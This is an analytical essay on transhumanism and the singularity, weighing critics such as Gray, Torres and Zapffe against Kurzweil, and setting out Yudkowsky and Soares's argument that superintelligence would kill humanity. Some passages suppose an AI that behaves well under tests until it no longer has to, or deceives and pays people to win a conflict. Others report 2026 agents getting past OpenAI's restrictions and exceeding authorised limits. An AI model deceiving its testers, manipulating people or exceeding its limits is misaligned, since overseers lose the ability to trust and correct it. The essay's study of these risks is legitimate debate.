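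Gray's *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) takes its title from the committee in charge of Lenin's remains. Tenner explains in the review *Do You Want to Live Forever?* that Gray discusses the Bolsheviks alongside a circle of upper-class English people who looked for scientific proof of life after death. Members arranged the birth of a boy whom they believed the spirits had planned as a messiah. Nobody told him, and he became a Guards officer, a spy and finally a monk. The Soviet story is much darker, because Gray argues that the dream of remaking humanity helped to inspire mass murder. Gray covers present-day believers only in what Theos' *The Immortalization Commission by John Gray* (2011) calls a short postscript. Tenner says Gray's method is to expose them through their "tainted lineage".

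Gray's next, more philosophical objection is that nature has no purposes for technology to complete, and that "progress" is a value judgement that no biological theory can supply. Darwin's theory explains how species change without supposing that evolution aims at anything. Kurzweil, however, says that evolution increases order, defines order as information that fits a purpose, and treats more order as progress. He concludes that the purpose of human life is to create more order.

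He is right on both points, but they weaken the forecast less than one might think. A process can continue in one direction for a long time without having a goal, as when bacteria become more resistant to a drug. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes a feedback loop, which can operate whether or not the universe has a purpose. But Kurzweil cannot justify the word "inexorably", because nothing in evolution would restore the feedback if it weakened. Good's version of the argument does not need this defense, since the people who design machines do have goals.

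Gray also asks why anyone should want to be a singularitarian. Kurzweil answers that reaching beyond our limits is the essence of being human. But people can exceed their limits in many directions, and Nietzsche counted compassion as one of those limits. Gray thinks Kurzweil has no grounds for disagreeing with Nietzsche, because any plausible account of a good human life would include the weaknesses that compassion responds to. He adds that love, courage and everyday happiness require separate people, so a merged planetary mind would lose them.

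Gray's claim about merged minds is serious for anyone who hopes to join one. His claim about Nietzsche goes too far, since a being that never aged could still be lonely or disappointed, and others could still care. Both claims concern whether the future would be worth having, and Gray says outright that one can reasonably remain agnostic about the science.

### An older hope with new means

Other scholars have traced the same ancestry without finding it embarrassing. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012), a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, examines millennialism, the expectation of a coming age without want, war or death. He argues that Enlightenment thinkers kept this hope but changed the means of fulfilling it. The scientists in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) work on prolonging life, restoring youth and making new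 species. Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin all proposed that people would eventually conquer death as well as oppression. Denis Diderot suggested in 1769 that brains might be taken apart and put back together, and that sophisticated machines might have minds.

This longer history makes Gray's choice of precursors look selective. Bacon's scientists also worked on conquering disease and controlling pain, and doctors now do a good deal of both. If the precursors include anaesthetics as well as the attempt to preserve Lenin's body by refrigeration, they do little to help predict which of today's hopes will fail.

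Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, separates two strands of transhumanism. One is enhancement in the present, through drugs, gene therapy and the like, which she calls straightforwardly secular. The other is the hope of immortality in computers, which she finds full of religious themes. Its followers, like those of the monotheistic religions, expect history to end in perfection, but they rely on technology rather than prayer, ritual and moral discipline. She cites Amarasingam, who counts futurology as a new religious movement because it has charismatic leaders, authoritative texts, mystique and a fairly complete vision of salvation. She also says that Kurzweil cultivates a personal cult.

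Amarasingam's criteria would also fit many political parties. A writer in The New Atlantis uses a stricter test and reaches the opposite conclusion. The writer argues that biblical religion is about a God who made the world, acts in it and expects things of people, and that most transhumanists don't believe in such a God. This is consistent with a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, reported by Hughes, in which more than nine in ten members expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, and about two-thirds were atheists, agnostics or other non-theists. Hughes adds that only a minority of transhumanists share the singularitarians' belief in a singularity by 2050.

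The closest comparison with a religious forecast is in *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012), which compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical whose *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) predicted the end of the world from the Bible. Lindsey expected Christ to take believers up into the sky (the rapture), followed by seven years of tribulation, a thousand years of peace and finally a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil expects mind uploading, then the singularity, then the spread of intelligence through nearby matter and finally the whole universe. Cole-Turner finds that both men believe the great changes will begin within a generation and come in distinct stages that we can know in advance.

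Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about the cause. Lindsey believes that technology mostly makes things worse and only God can rescue anyone, while Kurzweil believes that people build the machines that bring about the rest. Singularitarians stress this difference. Hughes quotes a list of such differences from Wikipedia, presumably written by a singularitarian, which says that the singularity has natural causes, has an uncertain outcome, depends on human action and takes no revenge on unbelievers.

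Some comparisons with religion fit certain believers badly. Hughes thinks most singularitarians expect to be among the lucky ones who merge with the machines. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may be the routine fate of humans who linger on Earth. Hughes also calls the attempt to build a friendly superintelligence "a form of magical thinking", which is harder to accept. The attempt may fail, but an engineering project to control a dangerous machine is not magical merely because the machine would be very powerful.

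### "A false religion"

In *The false religion of transhumanism*, the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín says that transhumanists want to "copy life, edit humanity, and delete death", that they mistake a simulation of a thing for the thing itself, and that they are building a digital God to replace the dead one. He calls their movement a death cult because it would sacrifice our species for the supposed benefit of a posthuman one.

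In *A False Account of Transhumanism*, Cannon (2024) responds as a Mormon and a transhumanist. He calls Gómez-Marín's portrait a straw man, and his own views contradict it. Gómez-Marín says that transhumanists pursue the singularity, but Cannon regards a singularity as a failure. He thinks people would almost certainly be doomed if they lost all ability to predict or control technological change. He wants longer and happier lives for people who already exist, and says that these people should always count for more than possible future people. He also denies that transhumanists have settled the question of copying a mind. In his view, nobody, including Gómez-Marín, knows whether brain emulation will work.

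Cannon agrees that "death cult" would be a fair name for people who think the best use of money is to push AI forward even at the cost of killing our own species, but he thinks a vanishingly small share of transhumanists believe this. He and Gómez-Marín therefore disagree largely about how many transhumanists hold this view, and neither gives figures. Moravec's remarks about the fate of slow humans show that Gómez-Marín did not invent this type of transhumanist. The 2007 survey makes it unlikely that the type is common, at least if most transhumanists do not expect a singularity.

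Cannon does not object to the word "religion". He agrees that transhumanism often functions as "misrecognized religion", and remarks that calling a religion false seems to imply that there is a true one. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, one of the largest transhumanist groups, had already drawn the parallels in a 2006 document, which matches the Millennium with the singularity, the transfiguration of bodies with genetic and robotic enhancement, and resurrection with indefinite life. Its members see the likeness as a reason to welcome the technology. Gray's comparison counts against transhumanism only for people who already think religious hopes are false, and they still need a reason to think that this one is false too.

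### Does the belief answer to evidence?

The usual reply to Gray is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for the laws of planetary motion partly because he believed that God had used geometry to design the heavens, and he was still right that the planets' orbits are ellipses. Gray accepts this point, writing that religious affinities do not by themselves invalidate Kurzweil's arguments.

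The origin of a belief matters when we have to take somebody's word for it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. Similarly, if singularitarians would expect deliverance whatever happened to computers, their confidence would not be evidence about computers. This matters little for Chalmers's three premises, which readers can examine for themselves, but more for Kurzweil's curve of overall progress, which depends on his own judgement of which changes count.

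Kurzweil's forecasts can be tested because he dated them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described the years 2009, 2019 and 2029 in detail. He graded his predictions for 2009 in a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that the thing would arrive within a year or two of its date. He counted both the entirely and the essentially correct predictions as successes, which gave a success rate of 86 per cent.

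Outsiders rated the predictions less generously. Alex Knapp, writing in *Forbes* in 2012, checked twelve of the predictions for 2009 and found one right, four partly right and seven wrong. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, used a larger sample and more judges, splitting the 2009 predictions into separate statements and asking volunteers from LessWrong to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. In his results, published in 2013, a little over four in ten of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". He repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, and more than half of the ratings were outright "false".

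Kurzweil's prediction about supercomputers shows how the same forecasts could receive such different marks. He had said that a supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second, by 2009. At the end of that year the fastest machine on the standard ranking reached less than 2, and none passed 20 until 2013. Kurzweil replied that Google's computers together amounted to a supercomputer of that power. On a strict reading he was wrong by a factor of more than ten. But a quantity that doubles every year grows tenfold in less than four years, so he had the trend roughly right even though he got the date wrong.

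A good record of predictions would not by itself have distinguished Kurzweil from Lindsey. Cole-Turner points out that Lindsey also proposed to judge predictions by whether they came true, and argued that the Bible had passed this test because its prophecies about Jesus were fulfilled. The two men differ in who decides what a prediction meant, and when. Lindsey matched ancient texts to events he already knew about, while Kurzweil wrote down in advance what computers would do, clearly enough for strangers to mark many of his statements wrong. His reply about Google is closer to Lindsey's practice, because in it he decides what the forecast meant after its date has passed.

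Lindsey did give one date that can be checked. He reasoned that everything could happen within 40 years or so of Israel's founding in 1948, which meant by around 1988. Cole-Turner notes that when such a date passes, believers usually keep the broader faith and revise the details, as the first Christians did when the dead did not rise within a few decades. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, suspects Kurzweil of something similar. She complains that his 2024 book revisits earlier ideas without satisfactorily explaining his missed predictions, and she calls the law of accelerating returns "a doctrine of faith".

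Her complaint about the misses is fair, but an unfalsifiable doctrine would not have produced so many identifiable errors. Kurzweil's forecasts for twenty years ahead did much worse than the ones he made in the same book for ten years ahead, and he made the forecast for 2029 thirty years ahead. His dates for human-level AI and for the singularity therefore deserve less trust than his 86 per cent suggests, especially as computing speed is easier to extrapolate than what people will do with it.

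Predictions about medicine can also be checked early. Sarosiek quotes a chapter heading from the 2024 book, according to which diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030. This is the point at which a year of medical research adds at least a year to a person's remaining life. In *The Singularity Cult*, the journalist John Horgan (2025) recalls raising doubts of this kind when he debated Kurzweil at a singularity conference in 2008. Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating technologies, and Horgan replied that science had made little or no headway against cancer and schizophrenia and could not explain how brains make minds. Horgan's title repeats the charge that the belief is religious, but his reply to the slides would apply equally to a belief with no religious history.

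### Wars, power cuts and moral progress

One of Gray's arguments does challenge the forecasts directly. In the 1980s he met some Californians who planned to have their bodies frozen. They told him that the means of reviving them would take not much more than a century to develop. He asked them to think about the previous hundred years, with its wars, its stock-market crash and the Great Depression. He reports that they "looked at me blankly" when he argued that the companies storing the bodies would surely go bust, the power would fail, and the laws protecting the dead might disappear.

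Hughes finds the same blind spot among singularitarians, most of whom dismiss wars, energy crises, bans and plain incompetence as unlikely to stop the trend. Kurzweil answers that his trends continued through past wars and depressions. The record supports him on computing speed, since his plot of calculators and computers covers both world wars. If one country stops making better computers, another can carry on, whereas a frozen body needs one particular building to keep its power supply for a century. Gray's argument is therefore very strong against cryonics and much weaker against an intelligence explosion, unless the collapse is worldwide or reaches the few factories that make the best chips. Chalmers would count such a collapse as a defeater.

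The same reasoning applies to life inside a computer. Gray points out that cyberspace consists of physical machines, so anyone living there would die if the machines failed. Kurzweil himself grants that software does not necessarily last forever. A very long life would still be possible, but this removes the promise of immortality, which is the part of the belief most like religion.

Gray's criticism rests on his view that knowledge accumulates, while gains in ethics and politics are easily lost because each generation has the same flawed nature as the last. e-flux's *Three visions of technological progress* includes a summary of his book *The Soul of the Marionette*, according to which technology will mostly amplify our greed, violence and taste for utopias. Someone can believe all this and still expect superintelligence, because an intelligence explosion requires only the growth of knowledge,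 which Gray accepts. Gray's *The human era is ending* (2023) even opens with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, under a heading that describes AI as a profound challenge to our humanness.

Gray's view challenges the belief that more intelligence will bring better behaviour. Kurzweil expects the singularity to end hunger, climate change and ageing. If Gray is right about human nature, the people who own the first superintelligent machines will be no wiser than those who owned the first atomic bombs. He would need a further argument to extend this to the machines themselves, since they would not inherit human nature as children do.

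## Can one expect superintelligence and still be a pessimist?

Gray rejects both the belief in progress and the transhumanist programme. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, rejected the belief in progress but still supported the programme. Philippe Verdoux was a pen name of the philosopher Phil Torres, now Émile P. Torres. The transhumanist writer Simon Young had told Verdoux that a pessimistic transhumanist is a contradiction in terms, but Verdoux set out to be both a pessimist and a transhumanist. Verdoux accepted that people will be able to redesign themselves and build superintelligent machines, and thought they should try, while believing that trying would make human extinction more likely.

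### Three arguments against progress

Kurzweil supports his belief in progress by comparing us with people of a few centuries ago, whose lives were short, poor and full of disease. Verdoux answers that Kurzweil chose an unusually miserable period. The anthropologist Mark Cohen compared health across history using ancient skeletons, the study of how diseases spread and observations of living hunter-gatherers. He concluded that health declined after people took up farming, and that for most people it did not recover until the twentieth century. City-dwellers in Europe from the fourteenth to the eighteenth century may have been among the sickest and worst-fed people who ever lived.

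This defeats the claim that technology and well-being have always risen together, but a transhumanist can still say that they have done so recently. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a later reply to Torres, Ozy Brennan points out that for most of human history only half of all children reached the age of 15, whereas 96 per cent do now. On that measure we are also better off than the hunter-gatherers were.

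Verdoux next argues that histories of technology include the problems it solves but omit the ones it causes. Early supporters of the petrol car promised that it would reduce pollution by ridding the streets of horse manure. Kurzweil imagines police nanobots that would protect us from "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. If engineers built both the goo and the police nanobots, we would be about as safe as before, but with an expensive defence to maintain. In *Rational Capitulationism*, a summary of the paper under the author's real name, Torres (2009) gives the more everyday example of filters that remove industrial toxins from drinking water.

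A count of solved problems is therefore a bad measure of progress. But Verdoux needs more than this to show that technology has done no good on balance, because some problems, such as death in childbirth, existed before any machine.

The third argument concerns *existential risks*, Bostrom's term for threats that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it might achieve. In 2002 he listed 23 categories, most of them products of technology. Before 1945 there were one or two, such as a collision with a large asteroid. Verdoux concludes that the number of categories will have grown 12- to 23-fold in the century to 2045. But the count depends heavily on how finely one divides the list, and four of the 23 categories are catch-alls for "something unforeseen".

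Verdoux also cites estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent over 500 years, which is about 7 per cent a century if the risk is constant. Verdoux reports that Bostrom put it at no less than 25 per cent over the next hundred years, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave intelligent life an even chance of surviving this century. Three guesses made at roughly the same time cannot establish the rising trend Verdoux sees in them, and Verdoux concedes that gloomy scholars may be more likely to write books on the subject. But even a one per cent risk from technology would be a large increase on what came before, since a kilometre-wide asteroid arrives only about once in half a million years.

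Verdoux extrapolates from these figures to an *existential risk singularity*, a future point at which new dangers appear so fast that they break the course of history. The definition deliberately copies Kurzweil's. Verdoux also argues that the gravest risks must be growing exponentially, because they come from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which transhumanists say are developing exponentially.

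The conclusion does not follow, because defences may improve as well. If the number of ways to destroy the world doubled every decade while the chance that any one of them succeeded halved, the total danger would stay about the same. Torres admitted in the summary that defensive technology might keep pace, and called the hypothesis highly speculative. The hypothesis works better as a challenge to Kurzweil, because anyone who expects exponential benefits from a technology that people can use for good or harm has to explain why the harm should grow more slowly.

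### The case for giving in

Verdoux argues that enhancement is dangerous but still recommends it, mainly on the premise that every available alternative would be even more dangerous. This position is called *rational capitulationism*.

One alternative is to give up whole fields of research, as Bill Joy proposed for nanotechnology. Verdoux expects a ban to drive the work underground, as Prohibition did with brewing, and would rather have professionals do it in a laboratory than hobbyists in a garage. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama would instead keep developing technology but forbid its use on human beings. This leaves the weapons in place and is just as hard to enforce. The anarcho-primitivists, who include the terrorist Ted Kaczynski, want to return to hunting and gathering, a transition Verdoux finds morally repugnant because that way of life could not feed the present population.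 The remaining option is enhancement, "the safest unsafe passage into the future", with the added hope that cleverer people would manage the dangers better.

That hope conflicts with Verdoux's own principle that any powerful technology has good and bad uses, since greater intelligence would also make terrorists more capable. The comparison with Prohibition fits some technologies much better than others. Anyone can brew beer with yeast and a bucket, but the most advanced AI systems need huge data centres, which are hard to hide.

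### From capitulation to TESCREAL

Torres later changed their mind about the remedy. In an interview with R. U. Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalls starting out as a critic of transhumanism and joining the movement largely because the technology seemed inevitable and opposing it pointless. By 2021 they had come to believe that people could stop, and were calling for them to slow or completely halt technological innovation. Their estimate of the danger had hardly changed. Brennan quotes Torres's view that, at the current rate of development, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if".

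Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI ethics, then coined the acronym TESCREAL for the movements they hold responsible: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the acronym dates from a series on eugenics that Torres was editing.

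*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the paper in which Gebru and Torres made their full argument. The paper is about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as a person at almost any mental task. They trace the values behind much of this race to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of safety to escape accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on this work to argue that the promised utopia leaves out Black people and other marginalised groups. It also repeats the claim that fear of an AI apocalypse has spurred members of these movements to try to build AGI first.

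Torres has some evidence that the ideas influenced the companies. Torres told Sirius that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, attended many transhumanist conferences, and that his co-founder Shane Legg spoke at Singularity Summits and received $100,000 from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. Torres also counts profit as a cause of the race. None of this bears on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, which Torres doubts mainly because climate change may wreck the civilisation that AI research depends on. In 2023 Torres also saw no obvious path from ChatGPT to AGI, but progress over the following three years has made that judgement harder to defend.

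Torres objects on moral grounds to weighing living people against vast numbers of possible future lives. Bostrom supposes a one per cent chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then save 10^30 lives on average. Almost any sacrifice of living people would seem small by comparison, and Torres asks what acts, if any, such reasoning could rule out.

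Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on it. Philosophers in these movements treat such results as paradoxes to escape, and people who devote their careers to AI risk mostly expect the danger within decades. Someone who thinks that AI may kill everybody in 30 years has reason to worry without considering trillions of unborn people. The dispute with Torres is then mostly about whether AI is that dangerous, and tracing the history of the ideas cannot settle that.

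Fewer people have defended the label than the worry behind it. James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the label in an essay as a conspiracy theory about a Silicon Valley cabal, and were still discussing it in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). "Conspiracy theory" is too strong, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky do belong to most of these movements at once. But the movements also include people who agree on very little. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share assumptions about voting and free speech that a medieval peasant would notice at once. Torres grants that transhumanists vary, and says the acronym is meant to capture the worst and most influential part of the movement.

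Brennan also turns the charge of sacrificing people back on Torres, who has called for an end to economic growth and to all attempts to control nature. Brennan answers that growth is the only effective remedy for poverty anyone has found, and that many disabled people and premature babies would die if people stopped controlling nature altogether. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated the demand. Torres told Sirius that people in their circle want good technology, perhaps on a smaller scale and without the giant corporations.

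### "Everyone dies"

Yudkowsky, who once called himself a singularitarian, is now the best-known outcome pessimist. He has not lost the transhumanist hope. He still wants to live forever, according to Torres, and thinks that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. He expects AI to kill us first. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think an intelligence explosion likely, and argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill every human being. Their argument has five main premises:

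1. AI companies can build a superintelligence and will do so unless somebody stops them.
2. The companies cannot choose what it will want.
3. Almost anything it might want would leave no room for people.
4. It would win any conflict with us.
5. We would not get a second try.

Thorstad's doubts about growth apply to the first premise. Slower growth may delay the danger by decades without removing it, because a superintelligence that arrived slowly could still be hostile.

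For the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Natural selection similarly shaped people to leave descendants, yet people invented contraception. Critics reply that evolution had no foresight, whereas a company can test a system, change its training and discard versions that fail. This is enough only if tests reveal a system's goals, and a machine able to recognise a test could behave well until it no longer had to.

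The third premise looks vulnerable because a superintelligence would give up so little by sparing us. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, a tiny loss for a machine that could spread through the solar system. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that a man with $170 billion will not give you $77 just because you ask, although it is about the same fraction of his fortune. But rich people do give away small fractions of their wealth when they care a little about the recipient. If training on human writing leaves a machine with even slight concern for people, the third premise fails, so the argument depends heavily on the second.

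One objection to the fourth premise is that intelligence is not the same as power. A machine would have to wait for slow physical processes to build factories or make a new virus, and people control most of the equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could get people to help by persuading, paying or deceiving them. This seems plausible for a machine with thousands of copies and access to the internet, though human help wouldn't guarantee its victory.

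The speed of the explosion matters most for the fifth premise. If AI improves gradually, weak systems will misbehave before strong ones do, and engineers can learn from the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method which works on a machine too weak to defeat us may fail on the first one that is strong enough. Nobody can safely test whether it will. A slower rise would still help, because the last safe system would differ less from the first dangerous one.

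Near-certainty that everyone will die requires near-certainty at every step of the argument. If each of five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 33 per cent chance, and at 95 per cent each it has a 77 per cent chance. But a one-in-three chance of extinction would be enough to justify the international ban on building superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want, even without the certainty their title expresses. Yudkowsky accepts that enforcing such a treaty might mean military strikes, even against a nuclear power. Torres condemns him for this, but Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI and has not explained how to enforce one without force.

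Some critics do not examine the premises. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot treats the warnings as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties and of little use for making policy. Like Gray's comparison with religion, this may explain why people find the story gripping, but it gives no reason to think the second or fifth premise is false.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 some of the people building these systems asked for a slower pace, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026). ANI reported that Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Anthropic released a new model ten days after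 the essay appeared.

OpenAI went further later that month, after agents had got past its restrictions. It paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits.

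These steps fall far short of the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Slowing down helps if the companies can learn from the warning signs in time, so Amodei's proposal depends on the pair's fifth premise being false or at least avoidable.

### What an optimist must prove

Amodei's essay also assumes that people can still decide how fast to go. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher bases his defence of optimism on a similar assumption. He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. It isn't enough for technology to improve things, since a miserable world would still be miserable if everybody got an extra ice cream each week, even though it would be better.

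An optimist must defend four premises: an account of the present or future facts, a set of values for judging them, the claim that the good outweighs the bad by those values, and the claim that technology plays a key role in that result. A proof that superintelligence is coming would establish only part of the first premise. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the proof, share Kurzweil's values and still deny that the good will outweigh the bad.

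One of the five critiques Danaher considers is the *values critique*, that people disagree about what makes life good. Some may think, for example, that a longer life would just be more boring. He suggests that optimists reply by citing as many values as possible, including health, wealth, education and equality, until critics find that things are going well by some standard they accept. This reply works better for the present, where one can check the figures, than for a posthuman future. It also doesn't settle how to weigh many small gains against one large danger, which was Verdoux's worry.

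The *treadmill critique* is that people get used to every improvement and soon want more, as the pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer thought. Danaher answers that this is true of satisfaction but not of everything we value. A person who lives to 150 has had more life than one who dies at 70, even if neither is more contented.

According to the *unsustainability critique*, growth will exhaust the planet. Optimists reply that products can be made with less material. An aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics answer that total resource use often rises even as each item needs less. Danaher thinks that economies can change what they are made from, and that an optimist need not insist on growth. He offers less of a reply to entropy, the tendency of the whole universe to run down. He suggests that future technology could perhaps carry life into new universes,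 but admits that this is very speculative.

He largely concedes the *insufficiency critique*, that machines alone do not ensure good outcomes. Societies also need institutions that choose which ideas to build. Markets select profitable ideas and democracies select popular ones, but neither reliably selects what is good for humanity. A race between AI companies is a clear example.

Danaher takes the *irrationality critique* most seriously. Nobody can reliably predict technology far ahead, so confidence about the distant future resembles faith. He thinks strong optimists cannot answer this critique, but adds that it counts equally against confident pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they predict only the end point, just as one can expect to lose to a chess champion without foreseeing the moves. That reply depends on the fourth premise of their argument, which is itself in dispute.

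Danaher ultimately defends a modest claim, that technology may help the good to prevail. He argues that whether it does depends partly on what people do together, and that they are more likely to act if they believe they can succeed. He concludes that they should cultivate this belief and act on it. As evidence he cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could affect the outcome. Extending these findings to humanity is a big step, because optimism about AI may encourage companies to build it faster, whereas a patient's optimism does not make the disease worse.

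His position also rules out very few pessimists. Torres, who in 2009 described their outlook as theoretical pessimism with practical optimism, could have accepted all four of Danaher's claims while expecting extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of them too, since they are campaigning for a worldwide treaty, which makes sense only if people can still choose together what to build.

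## Why do philosophical pessimists reject transhumanism?

Philosophical pessimists doubt that human life is worth saving, so they see little value in transhumanism's programme to extend it. This sets them apart from Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign against superintelligence because they think human life is worth saving. The Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe (1899–1990) made much of the pessimists' argument before transhumanism had a name. The American horror writer Thomas Ligotti adopted it and attacked the movement directly.

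### Zapffe and the surplus of consciousness

In *The Last Messiah*, Zapffe (1933) tells of a prehistoric hunter who wakes one night and becomes aware of himself. He goes out to kill as usual, but when the animals come to the waterhole, he feels a kinship with everything that suffers and brings nothing home. By the next new moon, his people find him sitting dead by the waterhole.

Zapffe thought that intelligence was useful but that evolution had given humans too much of it. The intelligence that let a hunter make a bow also let him see that he would die, that other creatures suffer as he does, and that nature is indifferent to his demand for justice. Zapffe compared this intelligence to a sword without a hilt, which cuts the hand that holds it, and to the antlers of certain prehistoric deer, which supposedly grew so heavy that the species died out. He thought that animals fear immediate dangers,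 but that people can also fear life itself and want more meaning and security than the world can give.

Zapffe argues that most people learn to limit what they are conscious of, and that this is why madness did not wipe out humanity long ago. He describes four ways they do it.

*Isolation* means keeping a disturbing thought out of consciousness. For example, adults avoid talking about death with children, some doctors attend only to the technical side of their work, and the police lead away a man who weeps in the street. *Distraction* keeps attention busy with new impressions so that it never settles on anything dreadful. Zapffe likens it to an aeroplane, which stays up only while it moves, and he thought prison a considerable evil partly because it removes most distractions. *Sublimation* turns the pain of living into something valuable, usually art. Zapffe gave his own essay as an example,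 writing that "The author does not suffer, he is filling pages", and considered sublimation the rarest of the four.

*Anchoring* means fixing some point in one's life, or building a wall around it, and treating it as certain. A small child anchors on parents, home and street, and an adult on a career, a firm or a cause. Cultures rest on a few large, shared anchorings. Zapffe lists God, the Church, the State, morality, fate and "the future" among them. Each one holds until people see that it is a fiction and no longer think they need it. When an anchoring breaks, people panic and look for another. Those who find none may cling to the old one and hide from themselves that it no longer works.

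Zapffe did not think any of these methods removes the trouble. His essay ends with a prophet, the last Messiah of the title, who tells people to "be infertile and let the earth be silent after ye". A mob led by midwives and pacifier makers then kills him.

### Is transhumanism an anchoring?

A singularitarian who plans their career around 2045 fits Zapffe's definition well. The date gives their life direction and makes death look like a technical problem that will be solved by then.

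Ligotti (2010), in *The conspiracy against the human race*, similarly explains much of what people do. Cleveland Review of Books' *Cosmic Horror at a Crossroads* quotes him on terror management theory, a school of psychology that traces human behaviour to the fear of death. Ligotti says people have invented a world in which they persist after their bodies fail, "if only symbolically". Transhumanists want to persist literally, so they look like an extreme case of this behaviour.

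Transhumanists are an odd case, though, because they talk about death constantly, while most protections against the fear of death work by keeping it out of sight. Biostasis' *Non-existence is Hard to Do*, a review that defends cryonics but is sceptical of transhumanism, notes that anyone who considers cryonics has to decide whether to be "born again" in a distant and unknown future. Only around 5,000 people have made arrangements for cryonics, while hundreds of millions believe in astrology, which suggests that very few people find cryonics comforting.

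An anchoring can also be true. One of Zapffe's examples is a child who finds security in the thought "In Autumn, I will attend middle school", and most such children do start school that autumn. A doctor who spent a whole career working to eradicate smallpox had an anchoring in Zapffe's sense, and the eradication effort succeeded.

Zapffe has a better argument, a version of the treadmill critique that Danaher considers. He thought people want the rise itself, "the gradient, not the absolute height". A private who becomes a corporal may gain more than a colonel who becomes a general. Zapffe concluded that this psychological law removes any ground for optimism about progress. In a later dialogue with the philosopher Herman Tønnessen, he compared a farmer who goes from two acres to four with one who goes from 200 to 400, and said the first gets as much joy as the second, perhaps more.

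If the two farmers get exactly the same joy, it depends on the ratio between what they have now and what they had before:

felt gain = k × log(after ÷ before)

Here k is a constant. Under this rule, someone whose abilities doubled every ten years would get the same satisfaction from every decade. Zapffe is right that satisfaction would not accumulate, but it would not decline either while the doublings continued. A person whose abilities had stopped growing would get none. Zapffe's law is therefore a weak objection to a movement that promises endless growth. It is a much stronger objection to anyone who expects growth to end in contentment, especially if growth eventually reaches one of the ceilings that Ord describes.

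Zapffe also complained that machines take over tasks people need to exercise their minds, leaving them in "spiritual unemployment". He allowed that the first cutting tools may have given people more to do. Exploring uncharted land by aeroplane, in contrast, used up at once discoveries that many people could have made by their own effort. Philosophy Now's *The View from Mount Zapffe* presents this as a warning that technology gives us ever more time to face our demons. A superintelligence that did all the worthwhile thinking would be the extreme case of spiritual unemployment. The complaint remains persuasive, partly because someone who loves life and enjoys difficult work could share it without being a pessimist.

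### Ligotti's three arguments

Ligotti draws heavily on Zapffe. Trine Riel, who made a new translation of Zapffe's essay, quotes Ligotti's description of Zapffe's thought as "perhaps the most elementary in the history of philosophical pessimism". Ligotti agrees that consciousness is the source of the trouble, holds that people are puppets who cannot believe that they are puppets, and wants humanity to stop having children. About a dozen pages of his book concern transhumanism. Baker (2016), in *The Horror of (Mormon) Transhumanism*, summarises the basic complaint that transhumanists' optimism feels good but nothing supports it.

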